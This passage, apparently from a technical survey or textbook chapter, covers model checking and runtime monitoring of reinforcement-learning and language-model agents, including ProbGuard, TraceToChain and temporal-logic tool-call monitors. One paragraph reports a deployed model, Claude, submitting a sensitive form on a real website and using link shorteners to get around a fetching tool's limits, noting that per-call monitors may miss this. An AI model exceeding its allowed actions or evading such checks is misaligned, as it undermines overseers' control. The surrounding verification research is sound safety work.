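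These controllers do not make an existing recurrent network easier to verify. Researchers have extracted controllers from such networks, but Chakraborty and colleagues note that extraction comes without formal guarantees. An engineer can model check the extracted controller, but the result applies only if the robot uses that controller instead of the network, as with the decision trees that VIPER produces.

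### Checking a team of agents

If each of $k$ agents can be in any of $m$ local states, the team can be in any of $m^k$ joint states. Three robots on a grid of 16 cells have $16^3 = 4{,}096$ possible arrangements, and ten robots have about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$. Checking each robot alone would take much less computation.

Marzari and colleagues define a team of cooperating agents as violating the specification if at least one agent can reach a hidden state in which its own decision breaks the rule. The checks on individual agents can run in parallel, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when these checks are enough to guarantee the safety of the whole team.

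Checking each agent against its own rule is not always enough. Suppose two robots approach a one-lane passage from opposite ends, and each enters only if it sees that the passage is empty. If they arrive at the same moment, both enter and collide, although neither has broken the rule "never enter an occupied passage". The team's requirement, "at most one robot in the passage", depends on the positions of both robots.

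Separate checks are enough if the individual requirements together imply the team's requirement and each check allows for everything the other agents might do. For example, the left robot might enter only at the start of even minutes and the right robot only at the start of odd ones. If crossing always takes less than a minute, they can never meet in the passage, and an engineer can verify each robot's timing without modelling the other. But a robot may have to wait even when the passage is empty.

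*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) checks all the agents in a turn-based game together. A variable in the model records whose turn it is, and the program takes the action from that agent's network. Otherwise it builds the induced Markov chain as COOL-MC does for one agent. In one game, three agents collected coins on a grid of 16 cells and could attack each other. The probability of being knocked out was zero for two agents and 0.1 per cent for the third, but these figures alone would not have revealed the 36 per cent probability of a collision.

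In another game, each agent repeatedly chose between a safer and a riskier option. The full model for 23 agents had about 101 million states, and the model for 24 agents did not fit into memory. With the trained policies fixed, Gross could check more than 100 agents. But the chain for 100 agents had only 100 states and 100 transitions, so every state had exactly one successor and the chain was deterministic. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would work for 100 agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. The check of a full Pokémon battle between only two agents had not finished after 24 hours.

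The results also apply only to one particular group of policies. If an opponent can take any action, the checker has to cover all of the opponent's choices, which adds back many of the states that a fixed policy would have excluded.

### The state of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of tools, runs the tools the model asks for, and adds the results to the conversation. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, reinforcement learning has become central to the later stages of training these models. In principle, an MDP can describe such an agent as well as it describes a robot:

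| | Delivery robot | Language-model agent | Common simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | one of four situations | the conversation, files, accounts and websites | a few yes-or-no facts |
| Action | drive or wait | any text, including calls to tools | the type of tool call |
| Transition | a table of probabilities | replies from tools, websites and people | frequencies in recorded runs |

A language-model agent fits the definition if the state includes the conversation. The conversation contains everything the model receives, so the model then chooses its action based only on the current state. But there are far too many states to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The conversation also grows at every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and its Markov chain is a tree that keeps branching. The delivery robot's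 chain can describe runs of any length with four states because the robot can be in the same state more than once.

The transition probabilities are missing too. Nobody can state how likely a website is to return a particular page next week, or how a customer will answer a question. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that keep only a few facts about each run, such as whether the user has logged in or whether the agent has exposed personal data. Such a model is small enough to check, but the result is reliable only if the discarded details do not affect what happens next.

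### Language models as memoryless policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used language models as policies in environments small enough for exact model checking. In an experiment described earlier, language models wrote the weights of a small network, but here they chose every action themselves. The policy is

$$\pi(s) = O\big(f(I(s))\big)$$

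where $I$ describes the state in a prompt, $f$ is the language model and $O$ extracts an action from its answer. Each state gets a new prompt with no earlier conversation. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The tool then builds the induced chain state by state and passes it to Storm.

The experiments used five small open models on an ordinary computer. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross an icy grid of 16 cells without falling into a hole, and it slips sideways in two moves out of three. The taxi must not run out of fuel, and the stock trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning for comparison.

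| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | 0% | 98% | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral's perfect result on Frozen Lake is misleading. The chain has only four states and ten transitions, as it would if the model always answered "up". An agent that does this slides back and forth along the top edge forever, without falling in or reaching the goal. The taxi results have a similar weakness. The prompt gave only the taxi's position and fuel and told the model to reach the petrol station, without mentioning passengers. A model could therefore avoid running out of fuel without delivering anyone.

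A deployed agent differs from these policies in that it uses a much stronger language model, remembers its earlier actions, and works in environments that nobody has modelled. It also usually samples its words with some randomness, whereas each result in the table holds for one random seed.

As with COOL-MC, a large network does not in itself prevent verification, but querying a language model for every reachable state can take a long time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Even at one second per answer, querying a model for a million reachable states would take nearly 12 days.

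### Markov chains from recorded runs

Researchers can estimate a model of the environment from records of what an agent did, instead of writing one by hand. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". It counts how often one combination of facts follows another and uses the frequencies as transition probabilities. While the agent works, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a limit, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent.

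In one of their examples, 184 transitions began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, and the agent turned the stove on in 31 of them. This gives an estimate of 17 per cent, but with so few observations the true probability could easily be anywhere from 12 to 23 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent completed 80 per cent as many tasks as without the monitor. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. They also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that contains no language model. At a setting that raised no false alarms, warnings came on average 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario, so some would be too late to act on.

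Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario, which they acknowledge is well below what certification would require. The number of observations needed for a statistical guarantee on the learned chain grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities affect the final result. In the driving tests this factor was between 10 million and 100 million, so its square is at least $10^{14}$.

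More data would not help if the chain leaves out something important. For example, an agent that has failed to open a file three times may be more likely to try something drastic than one that has failed once. If both situations count as the state "retry", the chain assigns them the same risk. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which tests for this problem by checking whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is known. The test detected the problem in all 15 sets of simulated runs with this kind of memory, while a simpler test that only compared how long successful runs took detected it in none.

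A chain that passes such tests can answer questions that an average success rate cannot. Suppose an agent completes its task at any step with probability $\mu$ and fails for good with probability $\epsilon$. Its chance of success within $d$ steps is

$$R(d) = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\epsilon}\Big(1 - (1-\mu-\epsilon)^d\Big)$$

With $\mu = 0.09$ and $\epsilon = 0.035$, the agent eventually succeeds 72 per cent of the time, but only 53 per cent within ten steps. On runs that TraceToChain had not used for fitting, its predictions of such curves were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. These runs came from a controlled simulation, so they show that the method can recover a suitable chain if one exists, but they don't show that real agents behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves tests on real software engineering and customer service runs to future work.

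Other researchers use similar models mainly for prediction. *SafetyDrift* (2026) looks for points of no return in an agent's behaviour and finds that they depend on the type of task. It replaces the model checker with a formula that takes less than a microsecond to evaluate, compared with 5 to 28 milliseconds for an earlier version of ProbGuard. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small finite-state machines from recorded runs within milliseconds and uses them to predict an agent's next step and its failures. These predictions can be useful, but they give no guarantee about runs that differ from the recorded ones.

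### Temporal rules for tool calls

A monitor that checks the agent's tool calls while it works does not need transition probabilities. For example, a company might require its agent to verify a customer's identity before it pays a refund:

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathsf{O}\,\text{verified})$$

The operator O means "at some earlier time". The monitor only has to store whether verification has happened, and it can block a refund attempted before then. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, considers it impractical at present to verify a whole system containing a large language model in advance, and recommends such monitoring as a complement. It also notes that this kind of logic cannot count, so a rule that at most 2 per cent of recent alarms may be false, for example, requires a richer language.

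Methods differ in how they connect rules to what the agent does. TemporalGuard, which *SoK* describes, first translates the messages of a conversation into statements that are true or false, so a translation error can hide a violation. *AgentLTL* (2026) avoids this step by writing rules directly about tool calls and their arguments. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also lets rules refer to the current state of a tool, such as the contents of a database. It assumes that no other program changes that state in the meantime, which would be hard to ensure on a public website. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors of this type offline, using the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and STAC.

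These monitors check whole runs, but only against the rules that somebody thought to write. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal known impact, in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching pages. Shortening a link and opening it are separate steps, and a rule applied to each call separately may flag neither.

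A monitor also cannot make the agent finish its task. It can block the early refund, but if the agent never verifies the customer, the customer never gets it.

### Proposals for models that agents learn and check

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* also sketches how an agent could revise its model of the environment while it works. For example, if a delivery agent found a corridor blocked, a language model would revise the specification and write a new model of the building as a PRISM program. A model checker would look for inconsistencies and violations, and the language model would use the results to correct the program. The agent would then plan a new route with the corrected model, collect more observations and repeat the process. Successful checks could also serve as rewards for training the language model to write better programs.

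This is a research agenda without experiments. If the language model omits the fact that a fire door closes at night, the check may succeed, but the robot may still get stuck.

The agenda's partial answer is to keep a set of models consistent with the data, and to accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. Some existing algorithms already do this, but *Foundation World Models* acknowledges that they need a lot of data and do not scale to general state spaces. These algorithms also protect the robot only if at least one model in the set includes the fire door.
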